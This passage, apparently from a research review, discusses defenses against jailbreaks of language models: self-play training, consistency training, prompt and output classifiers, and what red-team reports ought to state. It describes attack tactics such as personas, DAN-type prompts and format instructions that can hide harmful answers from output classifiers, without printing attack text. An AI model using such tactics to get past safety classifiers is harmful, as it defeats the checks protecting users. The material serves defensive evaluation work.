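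However, the test prompts drew their individual tactics from the same pool as the training prompts, and the researchers didn't deliberately keep any pair of tactics out of training. A stricter test would remove every training prompt that combined, for example, a persona with a format instruction, and test the model on that pair. On the DAN-type prompts, the success rate was still about eight times as high as on the composed ones.

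In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used one model as both attacker and defender instead of relying on a fixed list of tactics. The attacker rewrites a harmful or benign request, and the defender answers it. The attacker earns a reward if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a benign request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

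In theory, this could protect against every combination. If the game reaches an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If any prompt still produced an unsafe answer, the attacker would use it and the defender would do better to refuse it, so no such prompt can remain. But "unsafe" here means rated unsafe by the scoring model, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach.

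In tests on 14 benchmarks, with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method reduced attack success by up to 95%, though typical reductions were smaller. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept returning to a few themes. The method's attacker produced prompts that were 17.8% more varied in meaning than that attacker's, but this figure doesn't show how many combinations of features the method's attacker tried.

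In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train a model to respond to a request wrapped in extra text as it already responds to the plain request. A model that learned to ignore wrappers in general wouldn't need examples of every combination. They tried training either the model's answers or its internal activity. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to irrelevant cues, and training the answers worked better against jailbreaks. Neither method can help with a harmful request that the model already answers in plain form.

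*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a related method and a test on 100 new requests in the same jailbreak format as the training data. Success on that test would show that the training carries over to new requests, but not whether it carries over to new combinations of prompt features.

Even when kinds of prompt aren't combined, protection against one doesn't always carry over to another. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety tuning with three kinds of incomplete prompt, which models tend to continue, increased vulnerability to most of the kinds left out. Resisting new mixtures of familiar tactics, as the WildTeaming model seems to have done, may be much easier than resisting unfamiliar tactics.

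### Classifiers that read the prompt

A developer can also put a separate classifier in front of the model to block harmful prompts. The classifier receives the same variety of wrappers but only has to produce a label, so a required opening or an appeal to be helpful may have less effect on it. Unfamiliar forms of text remain a problem, especially if the classifier is smaller than the model and can't decode text that the model can.

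Some harmful prompts are also hard to recognise before the model answers. *WildTeaming at Scale* found that OpenAI's moderation tool sometimes missed subtle ones, and therefore also collected conversations in which the tool had flagged only the answer.

The rate of false refusals depends on what the classifier has learned to recognise. The MLCommons team suggests that refusing prompts with known jailbreak characteristics may do little harm to useful work. This claim is doubtful for features as common as personas or format instructions, but more plausible for rare combinations. Suppose 10% of ordinary prompts have a persona, 10% have a strict format, and the two are independent. Blocking every prompt with either feature would stop 19% of ordinary prompts, while blocking only those with both would stop 1%. But the narrower rule would let through any attack that needs just one of them.

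The MLCommons results can't show how often this happens, because the benchmark has no benign requests in the same wrappers. The team is considering separate tests for refusals triggered by the form of the prompt and refusals triggered by the request itself.

### Classifiers that judge the answer

Other classifiers check the model's answer before the user sees it, or while the model is still writing it. Prompt combinations might seem irrelevant to these classifiers, because dangerous instructions are dangerous however the attacker obtained them. The classifier would then need to generalise only across harmful content, not across prompts.

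The argument works well for features that only make the model more willing to answer. It works less well for format instructions, because they also change the text that the classifier reads. These changes can be hard to handle. The MLCommons judge made many errors on the labelled answers, even though its rules require it to score the meaning a user could extract from an answer, including one in code or part of a story, and it has a separate decoding step. For disguised attacks, it also receives the original request as context, which a classifier in a real product wouldn't have.

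A classifier can even create an interaction between prompt features. In a hypothetical case, a persona makes the model far more likely to answer harmful requests, and a format instruction has no effect on the model but makes harmful answers harder for the classifier to recognise.

| Features in the prompt | Model gives a harmful answer | Classifier misses such an answer | User receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
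| Neither | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Persona | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Format instruction | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Both | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The two features interact by about 17 points in the output that reaches the user, but they do not interact in the model's own behaviour. If a developer tested the model without the classifier, the format instruction would appear harmless, and if they tested the classifier only on ordinarily formatted answers, it would appear to catch 95% of harmful ones. They would find the weakness only by testing the whole system with both features.

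Tests from outside have the opposite limitation. They measure the whole system but can't identify which part failed. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) tested three commercial systems and reported severity-weighted success rates of 13% for techniques aimed at literal checks of the prompt and 72% to 79% for those aimed at output checks. But they inferred these checks from the systems' behaviour, so the difference may come from the models' own training rather than from any classifier. Outside tests also can't identify which part of a system produced a good result, such as the absence of universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the FAR.AI test.

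### What a test report should state

Maple and colleagues want papers on adjustable attacks to report the success rate of every setting tried, along with the best rate, the average and the union coverage. Testers usually have these data already, so the extra cost is small. For attacks that combine features, a report needs to state:

- the factors and the levels of each, such as three personas and two answer formats
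- the combinations tried, and any left out, with the reason (a covering array provides such a list)
- the number of requests and attempts for each combination
- the success rates of the plain request and of each component alone, on the same requests and with the same number of attempts
- the judge's error rates for each combination, and how often the system refuses benign requests in the same wrappers

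A benchmark like MLCommons's could meet most of these requirements without using more prompts. Testing every combination of three features on 264 requests takes 2,112 prompts per system, compared with 2,904 for putting each request through eleven attacks. With one answer per prompt, the margin of error for an interaction between two features, with the third held fixed, would be at most about 12 points, which is small enough to detect effects as large as those in the roleplay experiment. For a single area with 24 requests, the margin could reach 40 points, so results by area would need many more requests.

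A report can keep attack text secret and still name the kinds of features used and give the success rates. The MLCommons team also withholds each system's results by attack category until it can give margins of error that account for the judge's mistakes. Results for combinations of features need the same margins.
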